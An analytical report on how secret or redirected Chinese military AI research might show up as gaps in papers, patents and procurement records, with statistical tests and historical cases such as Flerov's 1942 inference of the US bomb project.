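ASPI is less cautious about China's test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, which the press reported in October 2021. It argues that the test should not have been a huge surprise, given China's share of research on engines and hypersonics. But the data cover 2018 to 2022, so some of the papers came out after the test. To show that analysts could have anticipated the test from published research, ASPI would have to repeat the count with only the papers available in early 2021.

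### Procurement notices as a check on papers

Armed forces also publish notices of their purchases, which can show whether they are paying for work on a subject. A paper usually can't show this. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), CSET researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for defence.

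The contract notices partly confirm what the papers suggested. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which often wrote papers with the Air Force, won 33 contracts, more than any other Seven Sons university. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, which often wrote papers with the Navy, won only four.

The contracts also reveal suppliers that a search for military authors would miss. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations with at least two contracts and found that 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Together, these companies won 764 contracts. iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Language research was rare in the military papers of the 2010s. In the AI clusters that Murdick and colleagues sorted by subject, it accounted for 383 of about 13,000 papers, compared with 5,503 for computer vision. The PLA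 may have become more interested in language since then, or it may have left the research to companies all along.

Universities show how incomplete the lists of military-linked institutions can be. ASPI's tracker of defence universities rates each one by the risk that its foreign partnerships will serve military or security purposes. Among the 51 universities with at least two contracts, McFaul and colleagues found this distribution:

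| Rating in ASPI's tracker | Universities |
|---|---|
| High or very high risk | 29 |
| Medium or low risk | 14 |
| Not in the tracker | 8 |

East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. ASPI has since updated its ratings because dozens of leading universities have moved closer to state-owned arms manufacturers, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*. An analyst who uses the ratings to decide which papers are military-linked should use the same version for every year, because otherwise a new rating will look like new military research.

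Purchase requests, which come before the awards, are better evidence of what the PLA wants. They cover unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA is looking for advanced American-designed chips and already uses Chinese language models. Requests involving DeepSeek's models became more frequent during 2025. Anyone can download these models, so the PLA can use them even if no DeepSeek paper has a military author.

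Procurement notices also have gaps. They leave out classified purchases, and a company that does well on a public contract may get later ones by private invitation. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues were also missing a set of notices from early 2023, so they compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent, although the study's figure is 16.

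An analyst also cannot extend the series backwards with older studies. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. The later total is eight times as high, but it covers a longer period and includes services as well as equipment.

Contract notices can help show whether an institute is still working on a subject after its papers stop. An institute that no longer publishes on drone navigation but keeps winning contracts for it has probably not left the field. If the notices stop too, the institute may have dropped the subject, or both its research and its contracts may have become secret.

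### Authors who obscure their affiliation

Most of the PLA scientists who went abroad appear to have been open about where they worked. But Joske's 2018 report identified two dozen new cases of scientists hiding it, some by using an outdated name for their institution and others by naming one that did not exist. More than 1,300 publications name the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which seems to exist only on paper. Nearly all the authors Joske checked worked at the PLA Information Engineering University. Almost 300 more papers name a surveying institute that the same university had absorbed in 1999.

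Joske found evidence of this in the papers. Some Chinese journals print authors' details in Chinese and English, and in one article the Chinese text named the PLA university while the English text named the invented institute. A tracker that uses only the English text would count the author as a civilian.

Researchers at the same institution also differ in how they name it. At a 2015 conference in Australia, nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists on the programme gave the surveying institute as their affiliation, while others from the same university used its real name. If the university told all its staff to use the other name, its paper count would collapse even though they were still publishing. The effect on national totals would be small, because the two names account for about 1,600 publications, while security-force authors published about 118,000 papers outside CNKI in the 2010s.

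Laboratories can obscure their purpose with a vague translation. In 2019 Joske identified more than 160 defence laboratories at civilian universities. Many leave the word "defence" out of their English names, and one type usually appears as a "Ministry of Education Laboratory (B-category)". A later study of 45 state defence laboratories that had worked with American partners found that almost all had dropped the word from their English names, according to California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds*. These names may mislead foreign partners, but an analyst who knows the Chinese names can still count the laboratories' papers correctly.

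### When one country classifies more than another

Comparisons between countries become unreliable if one keeps more of its research secret. China published 73.3 per cent of the most cited papers on detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons from 2018 to 2022, and the United States came second with 14.1 per cent, according to ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023). But ASPI says its tracker as a whole uses public data, so it cannot estimate the amount or quality of classified research by governments and companies.

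The published ratio equals the real ratio multiplied by China's publication rate and divided by the American one. Nobody outside the two governments knows these rates, but invented ones show how much they matter:

| Share of its work China publishes | Share of its work the US publishes | Real Chinese output for each unit of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.2 |
| 60% | 30% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 15% | about 1 |

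The United States could be doing as much research in this field as China only if it published its work at about one-fifth of China's rate. In other fields, a small difference in publication rates would be enough. China's lead in published work on the operation of autonomous systems is only 1.25 to one, so the two countries would be doing equal amounts of research if the United States published 40 per cent of its work and China published 50 per cent.

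Secrecy can affect ASPI's results in two ways, because ASPI counts only papers in the top 10 per cent by citations. A classified American paper is missing from the count, and its citations to open papers are missing too. ASPI notes that researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country, so some open American papers may fall short of the top 10 per cent as a result.

ASPI's data may also understate Chinese work. Its papers come from Web of Science and 98.7 per cent of them are in English, so it probably leaves out most of the Chinese military's AI papers. Many of those papers would not have been cited often enough to count, but an analyst can't assume that every gap in the data makes China look stronger.

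### Which silences an analyst could notice

A change over time in one country is easier to interpret than a gap between two countries. If the PLA has always classified half of its work on a subject, the published half still provides a baseline, and a sudden fall from it would stand out. The PLA was still publishing in mid-2025, when RAND (2026) used the PLA's publications and statements to assess its plans for AI.

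An analyst can detect a smaller percentage change in a group's output if the group used to publish a lot. Rocket Force authors wrote about 1,360 papers in the AI clusters that Murdick and colleagues sorted by subject, or roughly 136 a year. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 25, so a fall of a third would need another explanation. But only 25 of the papers were in the cluster on autonomous navigation for missiles, about two or three a year. If papers appeared independently of one another, the Rocket Force would by chance publish nothing on that subject in about one year out of 12. The probability of two such years in a row would be below 1 per cent.

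Some organisations publish too little to provide a baseline. Murdick and colleagues left out the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, because they found only 21 papers by its staff in CNKI from January 2005 to June 2020. If the ministry started a large secret AI programme and stopped publishing, the open record would barely change.

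## What would redirected or classified AI work change in the record?

If a state redirects researchers to a priority project, they may keep publishing, but probably on new subjects and with new partners. If the state classifies the project, their papers on it stop. A project may also begin openly and become secret later, so a group's papers might change subject a year or two before they stop.

Chinese officials can classify research at any stage. The 2015 regulation on scientific secrets (*科学技术保密规定*), issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the State Secrecy Bureau, covers plans and projects as well as results. If officials classify a project at the planning stage, outsiders never see a paper from it, but if they classify only a result, the earlier papers stay public and later ones stop appearing.

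An analyst could look for eight changes. The delays in the table are rough estimates, counted from the day the work changes. They assume the analyst checks new preprints and patent applications as they appear.

| Change | Where it would show | Delay | Points to | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer papers on a topic | A narrow topic | 1–3 years | Either | Wartime physics |
| Move to domestic or restricted venues | An institution, or the whole country if it is national policy | 6–18 months | Redirection or partial secrecy | Soviet journals |
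| Co-authors stop together | A group | 1–2 years | Classification | Wartime physics |
| New joint affiliations with defence bodies | A group or institution | 6–18 months | Redirection | Seen in China, but untested as a warning |
| Only students continue a topic | A group | 2–4 years | Classification of the senior staff's work | None, only proposed |
| Loss of foreign co-authors | An institution or topic | 1–2 years | Either | Studied as a trend, but untested as a warning |
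| No follow-up to a strong result | A topic or group | 2–5 years | Classification | Soviet lasers, inconclusive |
| Patents stop | An institution | 18 months or more | Either | Wartime secrecy orders |

### Topics and venues

Fewer papers appear on a topic if a project takes the people who write them, or if officials stop clearing the papers for publication. Chinese journals in fields close to defence already ask for clearance. Journal of Radars' *保密审查证明* (2024) is a form on which the lead author's institution confirms that a paper's text, figures, data and algorithms contain no secrets. Systems Engineering and Electronics' *保密审查单* asks for a similar form, although authors who haven't yet had the review can submit a signed undertaking instead. The forms are routine, so they aren't a sign of secret work, but officials could reduce publication on a topic without a public order by telling institutions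 to stop stamping them.

A fall in papers on a topic could equally mean that funding has moved. The Hoover Institution described in 2025 how China was centralising control of research through a Central Science and Technology Commission and reforms to grants and publication. If the authorities moved money from image recognition to robot control, the number of papers on image recognition would fall and many of the same authors would start publishing on robotics. To distinguish such a shift from secrecy, an analyst has to follow a fixed list of authors and see what they publish next.

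Researchers who study nuclear proliferation have tried to automate part of this check. *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024) treats an author's papers as a series of decisions and infers which technology the author is probably trying to develop. Each new paper updates the estimate, which might reveal a change of direction before the technology exists. The researchers demonstrated the method on 29,196 records for a civil nuclear technology, so it has not been tested on authors who were hiding their aims. They also note that an author's other activities can produce misleading signals.

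*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) has the same limitation, because it uses only open publications from 2015 to 2021. A paper entered its main nuclear collection if the title or abstract contained any term from a list that included "civil engineer" and "international community", so many of those papers probably had little to do with nuclear technology.

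A change of venue can show up sooner than a fall in output, because authors only have to send their next paper somewhere else. Domestic journals are still public, but the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's standard for technical reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, allows a level between open and secret for reports that contain know-how or sensitive information but no state secrets. Readership of these reports can be restricted for a time, so research can disappear from open venues without being classified.

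American intelligence saw Soviet journals become less accessible during the Cold War. According to *Soviet Science*, an article in the US National Security Agency's technical journal, most Soviet research papers carried abstracts in English and French until the journals dropped them. Some publications also had small print runs, so copies were hard to get abroad. These changes affected journals in general, so they didn't point to any particular project.

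China may soon make a similar change. Policymakers have discussed reducing the incentives to publish in international journals because they worry about leaks, according to the Financial Times' *China cools on overseas publication of scientific research*. Logos Press' *China plans to reduce scientific publications in foreign journals* reports that Chinese authors accounted for nearly a third of all papers in the Science Citation Index in 2024, up from about 5 per cent two decades earlier. New incentives could therefore move a very large number of papers out of international journals. The change would show up in geology and dentistry as well as in AI, whereas a secret AI project would affect only a few topics and institutions.

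Some public rules have narrower effects. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would bar papers from organisations on a US sanctions list, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Such a rule would move those organisations' papers to other venues even if their research stayed the same.

### Teams, defence partners and students

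A secret project may recruit a whole team, because its members already know how to work together. Suppose eight co-authors join one in January 2027. Papers they submitted the previous autumn may still come out that spring, and colleagues elsewhere may finish others. The first full calendar year without any papers would then be 2028. If all eight stop publishing on every subject, their work may be classified, but they may also have moved to a company or reached the end of a grant. If they instead start publishing on missile guidance, the state has probably redirected them, but their work isn't secret.

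New links with defence bodies are also mainly a sign of redirection, since an analyst can see them only in papers cleared for publication. A professor might take a part-time post at a defence institute and list both employers, or start writing papers with the institute's staff. The change would appear with the first joint paper, perhaps a year after the work began.

A single paper co-written with a military institute is weak evidence of redirected work, because defence researchers often write with outsiders. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* found that about 31 per cent of papers by US Defense Department researchers had a co-author from outside the department, usually an academic. The evidence would be stronger if several members of a civilian group with no previous defence partners began publishing with the same military institute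 within a year.

Chinese secrecy rules suggest why students might carry on with a topic after senior researchers have stopped. Under the University of Science and Technology of China's *中国科学技术大学学位论文涉密研究生学位申请暂行规定* (2007), staff should keep graduate students away from the key technologies of classified projects as far as possible, except for students sent by the military or other secret employers. Under the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *中国科学院大学涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理实施细则*, supervisors should divide up a classified project before students join it, so that each student sees as little secret material as possible. The national rules, *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法* (2016), issued by the State Council Academic Degrees Committee, Ministry of Education and State Secrecy Bureau, strictly limit the number of students on classified work and normally give them access only to the lowest level of secrets.

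If a professor's research becomes classified, the students may keep publishing on its harmless parts. This would be hard to recognise because students write many of a laboratory's papers anyway and supervisors usually add their own names, so the professor would still seem active. An analyst would have to notice that papers written by staff alone had disappeared, and would need CVs or thesis lists to tell staff and students apart.

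Classified theses would be released too late to fill the gap. South China University of Technology's *华南理工大学涉密学位论文管理暂行规定* keeps theses at the lowest secrecy level closed for five to ten years and those at the next level for ten to 20. A thesis classified in 2026 could come out between 2031 and 2046. The university doesn't allow theses on top-secret projects.

### Foreign co-authors

A foreign co-author normally needs to see the data and the code, so classifying the work should end the collaboration. Work that is redirected to state priorities but not classified can still have foreign co-authors. Two state-backed Chinese laboratories with ties to CETC, a defence conglomerate, have written roughly 3,000 papers with Western researchers since 2020, according to a study reported by Fox News. An analyst who assumed that state-priority work has no foreign partners would have missed both laboratories.

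An analyst tracking foreign partnerships needs both the number of internationally co-authored papers and their share of total output. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) compares shares across as many as 24 subjects, because raw numbers can rise simply when a country's whole research system grows. But an institute's share can halve if it doubles its total output while keeping the same foreign partners. The paper also describes co-authorship as an indirect trace of policy that appears only after a publication lag. Its analysis includes no data on the policies themselves, so it can't show that a policy caused a fall in the share.

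Travel controls could be especially misleading because they could reduce foreign co-authorship even among researchers who do no secret work. Chinese AI experts at private companies now need approval to go abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, which cites Bloomberg. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to China's AI ambitions. Those researchers will probably have fewer foreign co-authors if they travel less, and they are also the ones an analyst is most likely to watch.

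### Missing follow-ups and patents

A strong result usually leads to larger experiments, improvements and applications. If a state classifies this later work, the original paper stays public but no follow-up papers appear. To notice the gap, an analyst has to know what follow-up work to expect and wait until it would normally have been published.

In *Soviet Free-Electron Laser Research*, RAND's Simon Kassel (1985) compared Soviet and American publications from 1972 to April 1984 on lasers that draw their light from a beam of fast electrons. The Soviet Union had many outstanding theorists in the field, but its published experiments fell short of both its theoretical work and the American results. The missing experiments might have been secret, or Soviet laboratories might have lacked the equipment to do them. The open literature alone could not settle which.

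Missing engineering reports can have causes other than secrecy. Kassel (1974), in *The Relationship Between Science and the Military in the Soviet Union*, noted that Soviet basic research papers were far more numerous and sophisticated than engineering reports. The gap was just as wide for cars, televisions and cameras, so military censorship could not be the only cause. An analyst today could make the same check by comparing papers on drone swarms with papers on warehouse robots. If practical follow-ups are missing for both, secrecy is a less likely explanation.

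Kassel also thought the Soviet Union had no need to repeat its basic research in secret military facilities. The Academy of Sciences openly carried out the kinds of projects that the Pentagon performed or funded in the United States. A secret AI project could rely on open research in the same way and hide only the engineering, and the number of basic papers might then not fall at all.

In AI, a shortage of computing power can also explain why a published result has no follow-up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and testing them at scale takes far more chips. A university group may publish a promising small experiment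 and be unable to afford the larger test.

Changes show up later in patent records than in papers. If an institute stops filing in January 2027, its applications from 2026 will keep appearing until about June 2028, and it may receive grants for years after that. If it continues to publish papers on the subject, classification is an unlikely reason for the missing patents. The institute may have lost a subsidy or decided to rely on trade secrets. If both papers and patents on the subject stop, the institute may have made the work secret or dropped it.

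### How visible would 300 researchers be?

Suppose China moves 300 AI researchers to a secret project and none of them publishes again. How noticeable this is depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | People | 300 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Science's lower count of AI researchers in China | 30,000 | 1% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors working in China whom Carnegie China traced | about 4,170 | 7% |
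| DeepSeek authors with an OpenAlex profile in the first Hoover study | 211 | 142% |

The loss of papers would not be visible in national totals. China's output of AI papers grew by about 17 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024 in CSET's data, so growth at that rate would make up for a 1 per cent loss in about three weeks.

The 7 per cent figure is also a maximum, since it would apply only if Carnegie China had traced all 300. It traced only about 40 per cent of that year's authors. If the project recruited evenly from all the NeurIPS authors in China, about 120 of the 300 would be in the sample, and the sample would shrink by 3 per cent. But if the 300 all came from one company or institute, a laboratory with more people than DeepSeek's list of authors would stop publishing, and anyone who followed that laboratory would notice.

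### Testing one group, then a thousand

For a single group, an analyst can calculate how likely a fall in output is to happen by chance. Suppose a group of 30 people normally publishes 20 papers a year. If papers appear independently and at a steady rate, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* papers is *e*⁻²⁰ × 20ᵏ / *k*!. The probability of eight papers or fewer is then about 0.2 per cent. If the analyst chose this group in advance and it published only eight papers, the fall probably has a cause other than chance.

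The same result is much weaker evidence if the analyst found the group by searching. China's 30,000 researchers would make 1,000 groups of 30. Even if nothing had happened to any group, about two groups would publish eight papers or fewer by chance, and the probability of at least one such false alarm would be 88 per cent.

Real output varies more than the Poisson model allows. One large experiment may lead to five papers at once, and several students may graduate in the same year. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of spread, equals the average, which is 20 here. If the variance were 40 instead, and output followed a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for such data, about 18 of the 1,000 groups would publish eight papers or fewer by chance.

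The analyst could demand a larger fall before raising an alarm, but would then miss more of the real cases:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per 1,000 groups | False alarms with doubled variance | Chance of catching a group that loses half its output | Chance of catching a group that loses three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 papers or fewer | 2 | 18 | 33% | 93% |
| 4 papers or fewer | 0.02 | 0.8 | 3% | 44% |

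The last two columns use the Poisson model. A project that let its staff publish half as many papers as before would escape the stricter test 97 per cent of the time.

The way the project recruits matters at least as much as its size. If it recruits 300 people by taking ten whole groups of 30, the output of all ten falls to zero and stands out clearly from the false alarms. If it recruits 300 by taking three people from each of 100 groups, each group loses a tenth of its staff and would still be expected to publish about 18 papers. With the threshold at eight papers, the expected number of alarms across all 1,000 groups would then rise only from 2.1 to 2.6, which is too small a change to distinguish that year from an ordinary one.

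### Projects that might leave no trace

All these tests depend on a record of earlier publications. If the project hired 300 new graduates, most of them would have written too few papers for anyone to notice that they had stopped. Their absence would only slightly slow the growth in the number of new authors. The Chinese limits on classified work by students wouldn't prevent this hiring, because they apply only until graduation.

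A company that already publishes little could also take on secret work unnoticed. If it averages one paper a year, it would have to publish nothing for five years before the probability of such a long gap occurring by chance fell below 1 per cent.

Future projects may also need fewer people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development today, few enough to monitor, but expects AI systems to take over much or all of the research. A state could then expand a project by running more copies of a model instead of recruiting known authors.

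The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards work. Scher, writing about a possible international ban on some AI research, thinks the practice would adapt well to AI. But Scher expects it to help mainly against people who break the ban openly, for example by publishing forbidden results for ideological reasons, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. Researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing on the forbidden topics too, so an analyst could learn more from a new paper on one of those topics than from an absence of papers.

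## Has a gap in the literature ever revealed a secret programme?

A gap in the literature has revealed a secret programme at least once. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project to build an atomic bomb. But Flerov had already been urging his country to return to nuclear research before he noticed the gap, and Soviet spies had obtained far better evidence months earlier.

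### How physicists came to withhold their papers

*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, begins with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had been thinking about nuclear energy since 1933. Szilard had in mind a chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up further nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and considered secrecy alien to science.

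In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms, which is called fission. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. Only two groups were doing the experiment that could show this, one at Columbia University, with Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested keeping the work secret.

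By mid-March both groups had detected the neutrons. The Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers, and Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who came first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy and doubted that every laboratory would comply. He had also heard of a mistaken news release that made it seem an American group had already announced the main result.

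In April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Some of them alerted the British and German governments, and both countries began their first official research programmes in response to a published paper rather than a gap in the literature.

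When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and anything else of possible military interest. American physicists kept publishing until the following summer, but Szilard held back a paper of his own and persuaded others to do the same. Some of the withheld results concerned the moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons and must absorb very few of them.

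| Result, 1940 | Physicists | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor would probably work | Szilard | No |
| Carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be a moderator | Anderson and Fermi | No |
| A reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split | Turner | No |
| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium | McMillan and Abelson | Yes, in June |

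McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen the connection with fission, and their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, without any government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. It let harmless papers through and withheld the others, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates.

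American physicists therefore began withholding papers before the United States had a bomb programme. The government's uranium committee was almost inactive in the spring of 1940, and the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, in 1942. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) wrongly dates the project to the summer of 1940, which would make the project and the withholding begin together. An outsider who inferred a large bomb project from the missing papers in late 1940 would have been too early, because the physicists were withholding them in case a bomb turned out to be possible.

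The secrecy did protect the results themselves. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that Anderson and Fermi's figure for carbon could have led them to a different approach. A foreign reader could notice that papers on fission were missing but couldn't work out the carbon figure from that.

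### What Flerov noticed

Flerov had a personal reason to check the journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and the *Physical Review* had published their report. No American physicist responded in print. Flerov knew what kind of paper should have followed, so he could notice a gap that an ordinary reader might have missed. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

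Accounts differ on how complete the gap was and when it began. Dyakov (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked, says open papers on uranium disappeared from the middle of 1940 onwards. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance to the end of that year. The Linda Hall Library, an American science library, says Flerov found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. That is a little too strong, since McMillan and Abelson's paper was less than two years old when Flerov wrote to Stalin, and Breit's committee was still letting harmless papers through. The library also mentions *Physical Review Letters*, a journal that did not exist until 1958. A month-by-month count of uranium papers in a handful of journals would show how sharp the drop was.

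Flerov had the idea of a Soviet bomb before he noticed the missing papers. Soviet nuclear research had stopped after the German invasion of June 1941, and Flerov, then training as an aircraft engineer, got permission to travel to Kazan and argue at a seminar for resuming it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a letter he sent to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, which included pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Kurchatov did not reply. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the gap in American journals made Flerov even more determined.

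In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin. He proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

Another Soviet scientist had made a similar case 14 months before Flerov's letter to Stalin, without relying on a gap in the literature. In his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the government to organise military work on atomic energy. He relied on recent research papers, mostly from abroad, that pointed to a possible chain reaction in uranium.

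### What Moscow already knew

In the popular version of the story, Flerov reads the journals and writes to Stalin, and Soviet intelligence then confirms the suspicion. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* tells it roughly this way. The dates in Dyakov's history, in Kovalchuk and colleagues' article and in a 1995 publication by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) give a different order:

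| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | A Soviet spy in London confirms that Britain has decided to build a bomb |
| October 1941 | Soviet intelligence has the text of a secret British report on the bomb |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin |
| May 1942 | The Soviet government takes its first decisions on the subject |
| June 1942 | A state commission recalls Flerov and other physicists from the army |
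| September 1942 | The State Defence Committee orders uranium research to resume |
| Spring 1943 | Work begins in earnest |

The British document came from the Maud Committee, a group of scientists who told their government that an atomic bomb was feasible and recommended how to proceed. It contained information that a gap in a journal could not reveal, such as whether the weapon would work and which country was pursuing it. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also credits secret reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to nuclear scientists. Until then, Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

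Stalin may never have seen Flerov's letter. Dyakov says that the fate of the originals is still unclear, but that one of Flerov's letters did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee. Kaftanov already understood the subject, having visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn had discovered fission. The government's first decisions came within weeks of the letter to Stalin, so Flerov may have influenced them. But the intelligence reports had been arriving for more than six months and could explain the timing just as well.

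The letters probably had their clearest effect on Flerov's career. Scientific Russia dates his recall to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, but Dyakov's documents show him back at the institute on 20 August 1942, before the order to resume uranium research. His bomb sketch later appeared in one of Kurchatov's first reports to the government.

Flerov's argument could also have helped check the spies' reports. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the documents from England were disinformation, and officials consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence. Flerov had reached the same conclusion from public journals, which would have been much harder to fake than a single report. None of these histories shows that Beria used the letter this way.

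### Silences that misled or went unrecorded

Historians tell Flerov's story because he was right. If another physicist had written to Stalin about a gap in papers on magnetism and been wrong, the letter would probably be unread in an archive. Because of this selection bias, the cases people remember are not typical of all the cases that occurred, and we can't tell from one famous success how often such inferences are correct.

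A less famous gap from the same war involves a two-part review of uranium fission by the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton. The first part came out in 1941. That year they sent the same journal the second part, which included a correct estimate of critical mass, the amount of material a chain reaction needs to sustain itself. According to Dyakov, the journal printed it in 1983.

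An American who noticed the missing second part in early 1942 could have used Flerov's argument to conclude that the Soviet Union had a secret programme. That would have been wrong, because Soviet physicists had gone to other war work. Kurchatov had spent the previous autumn protecting ships from magnetic mines. By the summer of 1943 the same conclusion would have been correct, although nothing in the journals had changed.

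German scientists had also stopped publishing on fission, and Germany did have a nuclear programme, but its progress had begun to stall by 1942. According to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, the United States learned how little the Germans had achieved from the Alsos Mission, whose members accompanied the invading Allied armies. Flerov went to Germany with a similar Soviet mission in 1945, which soon found that the German project had not got very far. The lack of German papers was consistent with either a programme close to success or a failing one.

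After the war, the Americans assumed that the Soviet Union was working on nuclear weapons, so they learned little new from the silence of Soviet physicists. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that American estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb varied widely. The United States discovered the first Soviet test, in August 1949, with a long-range detection system it had set up just in time. It had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first test in 1953.

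To find out how reliable the method is, a historian would have to choose subjects and years without knowing which hid a secret programme, count the papers, mark every sharp drop, and only then check the declassified records. The Second World War would be a good period for this test because the papers Breit's committee withheld and the wartime secrecy orders on patents show what was missing and when.

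Such a test could easily give a disappointing result. Suppose that 40 subjects disappeared from the literature between 1940 and 1942, ten because of a secret programme and the rest because the researchers had been called up or given other work. An analyst who suspected a secret programme every time would be right in one case out of four. If historians later remembered only the most dramatic success, the method would seem to have a perfect record.

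### How nuclear inspectors use publications

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely reads scientific literature as part of its safeguards, the checks that states are using nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014), co-written by three IAEA staff, describes how the agency's analysts use papers and patents to work out which technologies a state has, what it might develop next, and which institutions work together, at home and abroad. The analysts then check whether the state's declarations to the agency are correct and complete.

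The records come from the IAEA's nuclear literature database, Web of Science, ScienceDirect and the European Patent Office. Schuler explained the procedure at a 2015 conference, as Tabirian (2015) reported in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation*. Software extracts titles, authors and affiliations and links the records that share them. This shows which countries are involved in an activity, what kind of nuclear material they are using and who their partners are. Analysts discard irrelevant records, then study the remaining clusters of links by hand.

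Suppose a state declares no research on uranium enrichment, but a university there publishes a paper on centrifuges with a co-author from an institute missing from the declaration. Inspectors then have a specific discrepancy to ask about. If the state declares nothing and its scientists publish nothing, inspectors find no discrepancy. The method therefore works best against states that are careless about what their scientists publish. States don't submit comparable declarations of their AI research, so the method would lack its most useful part if applied to AI.

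El Gebaly and colleagues also consider patents an early indicator, although the usual 18-month wait before publication reduces the warning they give.

Thomas and colleagues, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, combine two techniques to infer from papers what an author is trying to develop. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal that would best explain a series of choices, in this case the subjects an author publishes on. Bayesian inference then revises the probability of each possible goal as new papers appear.

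As a simplified example of the second step, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a group is trying to develop a certain type of reactor. The group then publishes a paper on a suitable coolant, and such a paper is three times as likely from a group with that goal as from one without it. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 per cent. A second paper that is equally strong evidence raises the probability to 50 per cent.

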